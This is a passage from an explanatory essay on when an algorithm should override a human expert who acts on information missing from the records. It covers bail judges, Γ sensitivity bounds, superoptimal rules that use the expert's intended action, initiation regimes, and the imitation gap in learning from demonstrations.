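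Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 cases between them. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes if their priorities may depend on the defendant's race and age, and at least 32% did if their priorities may depend on race and the seriousness of the charge. These are minimums, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and the judges underestimated the difference in risk between these two groups.

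Finding that an expert makes mistakes is not enough to justify replacing the expert in every case. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made mistakes, measuring success by a weighted average of missed court appearances and detentions and assuming the worst about the missing outcomes. Automating only the extreme cases where the mistakes occurred was never worse than leaving the judges in charge, and improved the measure by up to 20%. Automating all of these judges' decisions could make it up to 25% worse, depending on the weights.

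### What judges' overrides achieved

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) directly estimated the effect of past overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding. They wanted to compare the rate of missed court dates or new arrests among the defendants each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share. Again, some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were detained, so the records don't show how they would have behaved if released.

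Their solution also depends on judges receiving cases more or less at random. Among defendants whose risk score is below a given cutoff, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The analyst relates defendants' misconduct rate under each judge to that judge's release rate, then extends the trend to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff.

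On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

Private information seems to explain much of the difference. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded information. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they were using useful information outside the records. The others did worse than the predictions of theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Prohibiting all overrides would lose what the best judges know, but allowing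 them all would keep the errors of the majority.

Besides decision-makers who disagree, natural experiments like these need cases to be assigned to them in a way that is unrelated to risk. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges received similar defendants and found no sign of a problem overall, though the check failed for young black defendants. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. If lenient judges also arranged better reminders about court dates, for example, the comparison would mix the effect of the reminders with the effect of release. Extending a trend to a judge who releases everyone is safer when some real judges release nearly everyone.

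### Randomising some decisions

If cases were not already assigned to different decision-makers at random, an organisation can randomise some decisions itself. Random choices don't depend on anything the expert knows, so they remove hidden confounding on average.

Hormone therapy for menopause shows how misleading estimates from past records can be. Early observational studies suggested that it protected women against heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American project, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. Kallus and Zhou recount that coronary heart disease was 40–50% less common among women taking hormones in the observational study, but that researchers had to stop the trial's hormone arm early because heart disease had become dangerously common in it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.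 A common explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records did not capture.

A randomised trial of the clinic's profile A patients would find survival of 0.70 both with and without treatment. This would correct the model's mistake and show that no rule based on the chart can match the doctor's 0.79, but the model still could not identify which patients have the sign. Randomising one in ten of 1,000 profile A patients would also cause about nine extra deaths, because a coin flip would replace the choice of a doctor who usually chooses correctly. In profile B, randomising would cause no extra deaths because the doctor's choices are already random, but the clinic does not know that beforehand.

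Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care is usually unethical. A hospital can reduce the harm by randomising only patients whose doctor is undecided about how to treat them, though the results then apply only to such patients. Trials can also fail to remove confounding if participants drop out or do not follow their assigned treatment.

Old records can still reduce the amount of experimenting needed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a system that learns what it can from confounded records and then refines its policy through experiments. If the records show that even the best possible result of an option is worse than what the expert already achieves, that option doesn't need to be tested.

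### Putting a limit on what is hidden

An organisation that cannot randomise can assume that hidden information influenced past decisions only up to a certain limit, and then work out the worst result consistent with the records. The usual limit is a number called Γ (gamma). Let ẽ(x) be the share of patients with record x who received a given choice, and let e(x, y) be the same share among those who would have outcome y under that choice. The assumption, known as the *marginal sensitivity model*, is

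1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] ÷ [ẽ(x) / (1 − ẽ(x))] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the clinic, the doctor treats half of the patients in each profile, so the odds of treatment are 1 to 1. A Γ of 4 then allows hidden information to move the chance of treatment as low as 20% or as high as 80%, which are the chances the bedside sign produces in profile A.

The limit sets a range for each patient's weight, the number of people that patient stands for. An untreated patient in the files normally stands for two people: the patient and one treated patient with the same chart. With a Γ of 4, the weight can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, provided the average stays at 2. Of every 100 untreated profile A patients, 18 died. In the worst case, each of those 18 stands for 5 people, which makes 90 deaths among 200 people and a survival rate of 0.55, compared with 0.82 from the files alone.

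Kallus and Zhou use this reasoning to choose a policy. For each candidate, their method finds the weights that make it look worst compared with a baseline, such as current practice, and then picks the candidate with the best worst case. The baseline is one of the candidates, so the method never has to pick a policy with a worse guarantee. They prove that if the true confounding lies within the chosen limit, this policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow.

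The method was trained on the hormone data from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, plus an invented bonus for treatment to represent symptom relief. When the bonus was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method did better for some values of Γ. When the bonus was large enough that nearly everyone should have been treated, the cautious method treated too few women and did worse than a standard one.

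In that study, the alternative to the learned policy was to treat nobody. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) adds the option of leaving a case to the expert, who can see what the records omit. In its toy example, half of the patients have a hidden trait, and the score measures harm, so lower is better. For patients with the trait, treatment scores −2 and no treatment scores 0. For those without it, treatment scores 0 and no treatment scores −1. An expert who treats 80% of those with the trait and 20% of those without it averages −1.2, while treating everyone would average −1. But treated patients in the records average −1.6, because four in five of them have the trait, so a method that ignored hidden confounding would replace the expert with a policy of treating everyone. With a Γ of 4, the worst average for treating everyone is −1, which is worse than the expert's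 −1.2, so the method leaves these patients to the expert.

The clinic can apply the same rule to both profiles, overriding the doctor only where the model's worst case is better than the doctor's known result.

| Γ | Profile A: worst case if nobody is treated (doctor: 0.79) | Profile B: worst case if everyone is treated (doctor: 0.70) | Who decides | Actual survival, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
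| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Model for both | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.775 | 0.75 | Doctor for A, model for B | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Doctor for both | 0.745 |

A Γ of about 2.3 would cover the real confounding in profile A, because the sign only partly predicts who will survive. A Γ of 4 therefore leaves a margin and keeps the clinic from doing harm. But in profile B, where there is no confounding, it also prevents an override that would save lives. A Γ of 1.5 gives the best result in this example, partly by luck, even though it is too low for profile A.

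Gao and Yin found a similar pattern when they simulated three experts with different amounts of hidden information about loan applicants and stroke patients. Their method did best when Γ was set correctly for each expert, and its advantage shrank when Γ was too high. It often did much better than a cautious algorithm with no expert to fall back on. However, the simulated experts' decisions followed the same formula as the method's assumption, which favours the method. Gao and Yin also tested it on real people's labels of scientific sentences, creating confounding by deleting some cases. The method again did best over a wide range of Γ, but neither kind of test shows how well the assumption describes actual doctors. The method also takes the expert's results from old records, so it assumes that the expert will decide the same way after the model takes over some cases.

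### Choosing the limit

Γ cannot be estimated from the records, because they do not contain the hidden information. Kallus and Zhou suggest judging what values are plausible by leaving out one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out any variable except strong predictors such as age changed the odds by a factor of between about 0.8 and 1.2. Someone who believed that no hidden factor mattered more than these weaker predictors might want protection up to a Γ of 1.2. A policy trained with a Γ of 1.14 remained safe up to that level, while one trained with 1.05 could do harm.

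Statisticians disagree about whether such a number needs a concrete meaning. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes two views. One is that it is enough to know how conclusions change when the basic assumption fails, for whatever reason. The other, held by the economist James Heckman, is that such analyses will have more influence if they use economically interpretable models. A clinic has good reason to prefer Heckman's view. Someone has to judge whether 1.5 or 4 is more plausible, and a doctor can discuss how strongly a bedside sign affects treatment.

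Other recent work tries to draw stronger conclusions from a given limit. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) keeps the same model and seeks *sharp* bounds, which are no wider than the data and the assumption require. In profile A, for example, dropping the requirement that the weights average 2 would loosen the bound, lowering the worst case for treating nobody from 0.55 to 0.53. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the policy with the best guaranteed outcome from the policy with the best guaranteed gain over a baseline. These are the same when nothing is hidden but can differ otherwise. An organisation that already has a competent expert will usually care more about the gain.

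### When no remedy is available

An organisation with no randomised decisions, no natural experiment and no defensible value for Γ cannot claim that an override would improve on the expert. It can still report how well the expert has done, because the records contain the results of the expert's choices. It can also use a model to predict outcomes under current practice, as the insurer does with the pneumonia model.

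The records give only a range for the survival rate under the override. If the clinic treated nobody in profile A, the half who already go untreated would survive at a rate of 0.82. The other half might all die or all survive, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.91, a range that includes the doctor's 0.79. The width of the range equals the share of patients who received the other choice, and more records will not narrow it.

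The clinic can also work out how much hidden confounding would remove the guarantee of a gain. In profile A, treating nobody is certain to beat the doctor only if Γ is below 1.33, which means hidden information can move a 50% chance of treatment no lower than 43% and no higher than 57%. In profile B, treating everyone is certain to beat the doctor as long as Γ is below 2, which widens that range to between 33% and 67%. What a doctor learns by examining patients at the bedside could easily affect treatment by more than the limit for profile A. The case for an override is stronger in profile B, but it still depends on what the clinic thinks its doctor can see.

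*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, advises against trusting an estimate with a wide range until new data resolve the confounding. In the clinic, the most useful new data would be records of the bedside sign. The doctor mistakenly leaves one in five patients with the sign untreated and treats one in five without it. If staff recorded the sign, these mistakes would serve as an experiment. A model could learn from them whom to treat and reach 0.85 in profile A, as long as the mistakes had no other hidden cause. If nobody can say what the sign is, the clinic can record the doctor's intended action instead.

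## Using the expert's intended action as an input

A doctor may act on something that makes a patient look unwell without being able to say what it is. If the clinic records the doctor's intended action before anyone intervenes, that record gives partial information about what the doctor saw. Half of the profile A patients have the bedside sign, but among those the doctor intends to treat, four in five have it. A rule that uses both the chart and the intended action can therefore choose differently for two patients with identical charts.

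The doctor's intention can be useful even when it is wrong, as long as it is related to something the records omit.

### A casino that exploits its customers

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary casino. The casino has found that a gambler's choice between two slot machines depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though gamblers don't realise this. Its machines can detect drunkenness, so the owners set low payouts on whichever machine the gambler is drawn to. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally common.

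| Situation | Gambler's own choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose freely win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires 30%, so state inspectors run a randomised trial, paying gamblers to play a machine picked at random. In the trial, both machines pay out 30% of the time, and the casino passes. Neither set of results favours one machine, and an ordinary learning algorithm that tries both and tracks its winnings does no better than choosing at random.

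The inspectors can find the best policy by stopping each gambler just before the play, noting the intended machine, and then tossing the coin. Among gamblers who were about to play machine 1, that machine pays 15% of the time and machine 2 pays 45%. Among those who were about to play machine 2, the figures are reversed. Every gambler therefore does best by playing the other machine, which wins as often as a policy that could see the lights and the gambler's condition. The inspectors' trial did not reveal this because its results averaged the 15% and the 45%.

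Bareinboim and colleagues call this procedure *counterfactual randomisation* in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning. They note that people may change their minds several times before acting and that only the final choice counts, so the interruption should come as late as possible.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, the ordinary algorithm won about 150 fewer times than the best policy. An algorithm that kept separate results for each intended action fell short by 11. When it also started with records of how often gamblers won when they chose freely, it fell short by less than 1. Those records already show how often people win when they follow their intentions, so the algorithm has to experiment only with overriding them.

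### A rule that does at least as well as the expert

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, turn the idea into a general rule for medicine. Let L be the patient's record, A the action the doctor intends, and Y^a the outcome if the patient receives action a. The best rule that uses only records picks

g_opt(l) = the action a with the highest E(Y^a | L = l)

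and the *superoptimal* rule picks

g_sup(a′, l) = the action a with the highest E(Y^a | A = a′, L = l)

The only difference is that the second rule compares the actions separately for each intention a′.

The superoptimal rule can't do worse than the records-only rule. Suppose patients with the same record are split into two groups by what the doctor intends. The records-only rule gives both groups the same action, while the superoptimal rule gives each group the best action for that group. The superoptimal rule therefore does at least as well in each group, and so does at least as well on average.

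The superoptimal rule also does at least as well as the doctor, because it is the best of all rules that use the doctor's intention, and "always do what the doctor intends" is one of those rules. A rule based only on records can do worse than the doctor, even if it comes from a perfect randomised trial, as profile A shows.

If there is no hidden confounding, the intention adds nothing to the record and the two rules are identical. A developer who assumes no hidden confounding therefore assumes that doctors don't act on useful private information. Stensrud and colleagues suggest testing this by checking whether the intention improves the rule. If it does, the records are missing something that matters.

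### Recovering the outcomes nobody saw

To apply the rule, the clinic must know how patients would do if they received the opposite of what the doctor intended. Its records contain no such cases, but it can work this out by combining the records with data from an ordinary randomised trial.

In the trial, the average result of treatment mixes patients whom the doctor would have treated anyway with patients whom the doctor would have left untreated. The clinic's records show how the first group does when treated and what share of patients belong to it. Subtracting that group's contribution leaves the result for the others:

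E(Y^a | A = a′, l) = [E(Y^a | l) − E(Y | A = a, l) × P(A = a | l)] / P(A = a′ | l)

Here a is the action in question and a′ is the other one. In the casino, the trial average was 0.30, and the half of gamblers drawn to a machine won an average of 0.15 on it. The other half would therefore average (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45 on that machine. This matches the direct experiment.

In profile A of the clinic, a trial would find survival of 0.70 with treatment, and the records show 0.76 among the half whom the doctor treats. If the clinic treated the patients whom the doctor would leave untreated, their survival would be (0.70 − 0.76 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. Their survival without treatment is 0.82, so the clinic should keep the doctor's choice. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

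| Patients | If treated | If untreated | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A, doctor would treat | 0.76 | 0.58 | Treats, as intended |
| Profile A, doctor would not treat | 0.64 | 0.82 | Does not treat, as intended |
| Profile B, doctor would treat | 0.80 | 0.60 | Treats, as intended |
| Profile B, doctor would not treat | 0.80 | 0.60 | Treats, overriding the doctor |

Overall survival is 0.795, the same as when the clinic leaves profile A to the doctor and profile B to the model. The clinic no longer has to guess how strong the hidden confounding is, but it needs a trial. Survival is still below the best possible 0.825 because the doctor's intention is an imperfect clue to the bedside sign, and the rule repeats the doctor's mistakes on profile A patients.

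A shortcut is to compare the doctor's results with those of treating everyone, since the two policies differ only for patients the doctor would leave untreated. If treating everyone gives a worse result, those patients must be better off untreated. In profile A, treating everyone scores 0.70 and the doctor scores 0.79, so the doctor's decisions not to treat should stand. In profile B, treating everyone scores 0.80 and the doctor scores 0.70, so those decisions should be overridden.

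The trial does not need to record doctors' intentions, but its patients must come from the same population as the records. Stensrud and colleagues suggest ensuring this with a three-arm trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment, no treatment, or whatever the doctor prefers. The subtraction works only when there are two options. With three, subtracting the known group from the trial average for one option leaves two unknown groups mixed together, so the clinic would have to ask doctors which option they intend and randomise patients separately for each intended option.

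### When the intention improves the result

*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022) shows that the combined rule is strictly better than the records-only rule if, for at least one record, treatment helps the patients whom the expert intends to treat and harms the others, or the reverse, as in profile A. It is strictly better than the expert if, for at least one record, treatment harms the patients whom the expert would treat or helps those whom the expert would not, as in profile B.

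They also state that the rule beats both rivals only if, for some record, treatment harms the patients the expert would treat and helps the others. This is true among patients who all have the same record, but not for the clinic as a whole. Neither profile in the clinic meets this condition, yet the rule beats both rivals overall because it does better than the model in one profile and better than the doctor in the other.

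Their toy example shows why even a bad expert can help. The best action depends on one recorded trait and one hidden trait, and the expert responds only to the hidden one. An expert who always responds correctly scores 0.6 on average. The best rule that uses only the record scores 0.4, and a rule that uses both the record and the expert's action scores 1.0. An expert who always responds in the wrong direction scores −0.6, but the combined rule still scores 1.0 because the expert's action reveals the hidden trait just as clearly. If the expert responds correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, their action is too weak a clue to change the best choice, and the combined rule scores 0.4, the same as the rule that uses only the record.

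### Three instructions for the doctor

A hospital may not want an algorithm that takes the doctor's opinion as an input and then tells the doctor what to do. Stensrud and colleagues show that when there are two options, the superoptimal rule is equivalent to giving the doctor one of three instructions, chosen using only the patient's record.

1. Follow the records-only rule, if the same action is best whatever the doctor intends.
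2. Follow your own intention, if each intention is right for the patients in whom it arises.
3. Do the opposite of what you intend, if each intention is wrong for those patients.

The clinic would give the first instruction in profile B and the second in profile A. The gamblers in the casino would receive the third.

Stensrud and colleagues offer a historical case for the third instruction, to reverse the expert's decision, although it sounds absurd. In their account, nineteenth-century doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected a complicated birth, and the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women died more often of childbed fever. They were the most likely to need surgery, and the surgeons often came straight from autopsies with unwashed hands. Some women would have done better if the hospitals had admitted those at low risk and sent those at high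 risk elsewhere. If the wards had been worse for everyone, the first instruction, to admit nobody, would have been enough.

The lasting remedy was for surgeons to wash their hands. Stensrud and colleagues therefore treat the third instruction as a warning that doctors may be doing systematic harm for an unknown reason, and that someone should investigate.

An algorithm can also show the doctor its recommendation for each possible intention, so the doctor doesn't have to reveal the real one. A doctor about to withhold treatment would see whether the algorithm also recommended withholding it, and could reconsider. But if the doctor can disregard the recommendation, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

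### Evidence from intensive care

Stensrud and colleagues tried the method on 13,011 deteriorating patients whom 48 British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. The hospitals admitted 10,478 of them within four hours. The algorithm received each patient's age, sex and organ failure score, while the doctors could also see the patient. The outcome was seven-day survival.

There was no randomised trial, so the analysis used a natural experiment. Patients are less likely to get a bed promptly when the unit is fuller than usual, and the analysis assumed that the unit's fullness affects survival only through prompt admission. That assumption would fail if, for example, a crowded unit also gave worse care.

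| Who decides | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 0.86 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Best rule on records alone | 0.93 | 0.40–1.00 |
| Superoptimal rule | 0.97 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Superoptimal rule that also uses bed occupancy | 0.98 | 0.77–1.00 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the intervals are too wide to show that any of the rules would beat the doctors. Stensrud and colleagues warn against strong conclusions.

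The last row shows how circumstances can make an intention more informative. If doctors admit nearly everyone when beds are free but only severe cases when beds are scarce, an admission on a busy day is stronger evidence that the patient is severely ill than an admission on a quiet day. Bed occupancy can therefore improve the rule even if it is unrelated to how ill the patients are.

The analysis used these doctors' actual decisions, and nobody asked them what they intended. Some patients may have missed prompt admission because there was no bed or too few staff. In such a case, a doctor asked "would you promptly admit this patient?" might say yes, so the answer would mean something different from the recorded decision.

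A natural experiment sometimes shows what to do under one intended action but not under another. Stensrud and colleagues reanalysed a study in Sumatra that offered vitamin A for young children in some villages and not in others. Families in the other villages could not get the supplement, so the data show that it raised one-year survival by about 3 per thousand among children who would take it if offered. For children who would not take it, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 330 per thousand to a gain of 7.

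### Decisions that repeat

Wang and colleagues extend their method to treatments that involve a series of decisions, and call the extension *super reinforcement learning*. One of their examples is deep brain stimulation for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The patient knows how they feel and decides when to switch the stimulation on, while a machine can measure the brain's electrical activity. A rule could use both the patient's choice and the measurements. It would need to track what the patient chose at each step as well as what the machine did, because the two may differ. The roles can also be reversed, so that a human trader uses a program's recommendation as a clue to patterns in more data than any person could read.

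This approach requires the expert to recommend an action at every step, including after the algorithm has overruled them. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, explain why it is hard to learn from old records what an expert would recommend after being overruled. If an algorithm overrules a doctor in January, the doctor's intention in April will depend on how the patient responded to a treatment the doctor did not choose. Old records contain no such intentions because patients always received the treatment their doctor chose.

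Their solution is an *initiation regime*, which follows the expert up to some point and then hands the remaining decisions to an algorithm. The algorithm can use the patient's history, the expert's earlier decisions and the expert's intention at the moment of the handover, but needs no further input from the expert. The handover can come at a different time for each patient. It can also happen immediately or never, so the best initiation regime does at least as well as either the algorithm or the expert alone. A rule that used the expert's intentions at every step could do better, but it would be harder to learn.

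An initiation regime makes most sense when the expert's advantage is greatest at the start. Early on, a doctor may notice frailty or side effects that nobody has recorded. Later, test results and the response to treatment enter the record, which can remove the doctor's advantage over the algorithm. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of drugs that prevent blood clots, in which doctors chose the doses for 79% of the computer group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history to choose them. The computer group's clotting measurements were closer to target than those of patients under standard care. The comparison does not show whether the program would have done worse if it had started immediately.

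Adding an ordinary trial to the records is no longer enough to find the best rule. The records cover patients who follow the doctor throughout, and the trial covers patients whose treatment is random from the start, but neither covers patients who follow the doctor for a while and then switch. Laurendeau and colleagues propose a trial in which chance determines, at each decision, whether a patient stays with the doctor or receives random treatments from then on. With two decisions and two options at each, this requires seven groups instead of the usual four.

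An example with synthetic data applies the method to chronic back pain. The first decision is between a drug and self-care, and the second, three months later, is between exercise with manual therapy and a form of psychological therapy. The simulated doctors responded to something outside the records. On a scale where higher is better, the doctors averaged 9.80, the algorithm 9.88 and the initiation regime 10.10. When the researchers changed how the hidden factor altered the effects of treatment, the averages became 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. Because the data are synthetic and the real pain scale stops at 10, these results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how much it would help actual patients.

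### How often to ask

Asking the expert at every step takes time and prevents the machine from running by itself. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between optimality and autonomy, where autonomy is the machine's ability to work without human input. For example, a self-driving car might be allowed to ask for the driver's intention during at most 10% of the journey. Their method looks for the best policy within such a limit, including when to ask.

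In a simulation where the expert's intention revealed a hidden factor at every step, the machine did only slightly better with a budget of 10% than if it never asked. With a budget of 90%, it did almost as well as if it always asked. A small budget should help more when only a few situations involve hidden information. The clinic, for example, never needs to ask about profile B patients, because it will treat them whatever the doctor says.

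### Whether the stated intention is real

These methods assume that experts will keep forming and reporting intentions as they did when the data were gathered. Laurendeau and colleagues argue that experts who can't enforce their choices have little reason to state them, or even to think about them, especially after an algorithm has overruled them many times. They have not measured this effect, but their argument suggests asking experts only where the answer can affect the decision. In profile A, the clinic always does what the doctor says, so the doctor has good reason to take the question seriously.

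The problem is worse when the instruction is to do the opposite of what the expert intends. Suppose the casino's gamblers learn that an attendant will send them to whichever machine they do not name. A gambler who still trusts their instincts can get the machine they want by naming the other one. Their chance of winning then falls from 45% back to 15%, half of what a coin toss would give them. A doctor who strongly believes that a patient needs an intensive care bed could mislead an algorithm in the same way.

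An honest answer about the doctor's intention can also become uninformative if the doctor sees advice before giving it. Suppose a model trained on the confounded files recommends treating nobody in profile A, and the doctor adopts that view before stating an intention. The stated intention then no longer reflects the bedside sign, and following it gives a survival rate of 0.70 instead of 0.79. The clinic should therefore record the intention before it displays any advice. Stensrud and colleagues add that measuring how advice changes decisions requires recording the intention both before and after the advice.

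Publishing the study's results can have a similar effect. Doctors who learn that the opposite decisions would have been better will probably change what they do, and an algorithm that keeps reversing their decisions will then reverse good ones. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended if they had not seen the results, but probably few could answer accurately.

Even if nobody reacts to the algorithm, a rule that uses the expert's intention can perform worse when the expert is replaced. The rule for profile A relies on a doctor who makes the right choice 80% of the time. With a new doctor who cannot recognise the sign and is right only half the time, the same rule gives 0.70, no better than the model. With one who is right 40% of the time, it gives 0.67. A records-only rule does not have this weakness, though it can also fail if the patients change. A clinic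 that uses intentions should recheck the rule whenever its staff changes, and a hospital with many doctors should not assume that the same intention means the same thing from each of them.

### Small samples and mismatched data

The guarantee applies to the true superoptimal rule, but a clinic has only an estimate of it. In profile A, the clinic should override the doctor's decisions not to treat only if treating everyone would give a higher survival rate than the doctor's 0.79. The true rate with everyone treated is 0.70, but if the trial treats only 25 patients, there is about a one in five chance that 20 or more will survive, which would make treating everyone look better than following the doctor. With 100 patients, the chance of this mistake is below 2%.

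Errors grow when the doctor rarely intends one of the actions, because the formula divides by the share of patients for whom the doctor intends it. If a doctor leaves only 5% of patients untreated, an error of one percentage point in the trial average becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate for those patients.

A mismatch between the trial and the records causes the same kind of harm, and a larger sample does not fix it. If the trial enrolled healthier profile A patients, of whom 80% survived with treatment, the formula would give (0.80 − 0.76 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84 for the patients whom the doctor would leave untreated. That is higher than their actual survival rate of 0.82 without treatment, so the clinic would start treating them, and their survival would fall to 0.64. The three-arm trial avoids this because all its patients come from the same pool. Its third arm also measures the doctor's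 current performance, so the clinic does not have to rely on old records.

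## Learning from demonstrations or ratings by someone who sees different things

The rule that uses the doctor's intention needs a doctor for every new patient. Many organisations would prefer a model that learns from the expert during training and then works alone. The model can copy the expert's recorded decisions (*imitation learning*) or learn from somebody's ratings of its attempts. With either method, the teacher and the model may see different information.

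In profile A of the clinic, a model that reads only the chart can learn that the doctor treats half of the patients, but not which half, so a faithful copy treats half of them at random and survival falls from 0.79 to 0.70. In profile B, where the doctor chooses at random, survival under the copy is also 0.70. The copy's overall survival rate is therefore 0.70, which is worse than the doctor's 0.745.

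### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the copy's the *imitation gap*. If o is what the learner sees and s is the full situation, they prove that a perfect imitator ends up with

copy(o) = average of teacher(s) over all situations s that look like o

For example, suppose an agent faces two closed doors. It gains 10 points for opening the safe one and loses 10 for opening the other. The expert knows which is safe. The learner doesn't, but it can look through a window first, for a 1-point penalty.

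| Who acts | What they do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Opens the safe door | 10 |
| Copy of the expert | Opens a door at random | 0 |
| Best policy for the learner | Looks first, then opens the safe door | 9 |

The expert has no reason to look through the window, so the demonstrations never show it looking. More demonstrations only bring the copy closer to choosing each door half the time. The fair target for the learner is 9 rather than the expert's 10. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses the same standard, because a student usually can't match a teacher who knows more.

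*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar problem on a small grid. An agent lost 2 points for each move and 100 for hitting a hazard, and gained 20 for reaching the goal. The expert knew where the goal was and scored 6. The learner could score 2 by making a detour to press a button that revealed the goal's location, but a learner trained to copy the expert never pressed it and averaged −54. In another grid, the expert crossed a frozen lake by avoiding a patch of weak ice that the learner could not see. The learner that copied it also crossed the lake and averaged −26.6, when walking around the lake would have scored 4.

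The same mistake could be fatal on a road. In Warrington and colleagues' driving simulation, a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. The expert knew whether the child was there and slowed down only when there was one. The copy could see only through a front camera, so it started to brake when the child appeared, often too late. A careful driver with the copy's view would pass every parked truck slowly, but the expert never demonstrated that.

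Even a small difference between what the teacher and the student can see may hurt the student's performance. Weihs and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a grid and varied how many squares each could see. Students came close to their best possible performance when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when the teacher saw slightly further.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

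A copy that remembers its own past actions can also wrongly treat them as evidence of what the expert knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But if the model then picks box 1 at random, it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

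Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The location of the prize is a hidden confounder. They correct the error by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which says nothing about where the prize was beforehand:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own decision to open it. This problem disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert, because its own action then adds no evidence beyond what it already sees.

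Over a long series of actions, self-delusion can outweigh direct evidence. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five slot machines, only one of which is correct. Suppose the expert plays the correct machine 95% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time. After each play, a light shows whether the choice was correct, but it is wrong 20% of the time.

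The copy first picks machine 1 at random, and the light signals that this is wrong. That should divide the odds that machine 1, rather than machine 2, is correct by four. But an expert would be 76 times as likely to play machine 1 if it were correct as if machine 2 were. A copy that mistakes its own play for the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by 76, so they rise by a factor of 19 even though the light signalled that machine 1 was wrong.

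In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, some copies kept playing their first machine and were still right only one time in five after 2,000 plays. Small changes in the expert's error rate or the light's reliability could determine whether a copy succeeded or failed. Copies did better when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices were then weaker evidence. Engineers had already seen a similar problem in self-driving cars, which would learn to repeat their last steering or braking action.

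The remedy is to train the learner on its own attempts, with the expert saying what they would have done at each point. The earlier choices in this training data are the learner's own guesses, which don't predict the expert's answer, so it learns to rely on the lights, which do. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a learner's average performance approaches the expert's over a long episode if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. A copy trained only on the expert's records has no such guarantee, because its early mistakes can affect everything that follows.

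They also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the learner a memory of the last five steps made plain copying worse, but caused no similar drop when the robots had trained on their own attempts.

This remedy would not solve the two-door problem if the wrong door ended the game, because the learner could not recover. It also doesn't teach the learner to look through the window. The slot machines give feedback whenever somebody plays, so the learner can get it without doing anything the expert wouldn't do.

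### Teaching what the expert never does

To learn to look first, the learner needs something besides the expert's example. The obvious choice is *reinforcement learning*, in which the learner tries actions and keeps those that score well. It can be very slow by itself, so Weihs and colleagues combine it with imitation and choose the balance case by case. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second copy purely to imitate the teacher and measures d, how far this copy's choices are from the teacher's. The main learner then minimises

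w × (imitation error) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning error), with w = e^(−αd)

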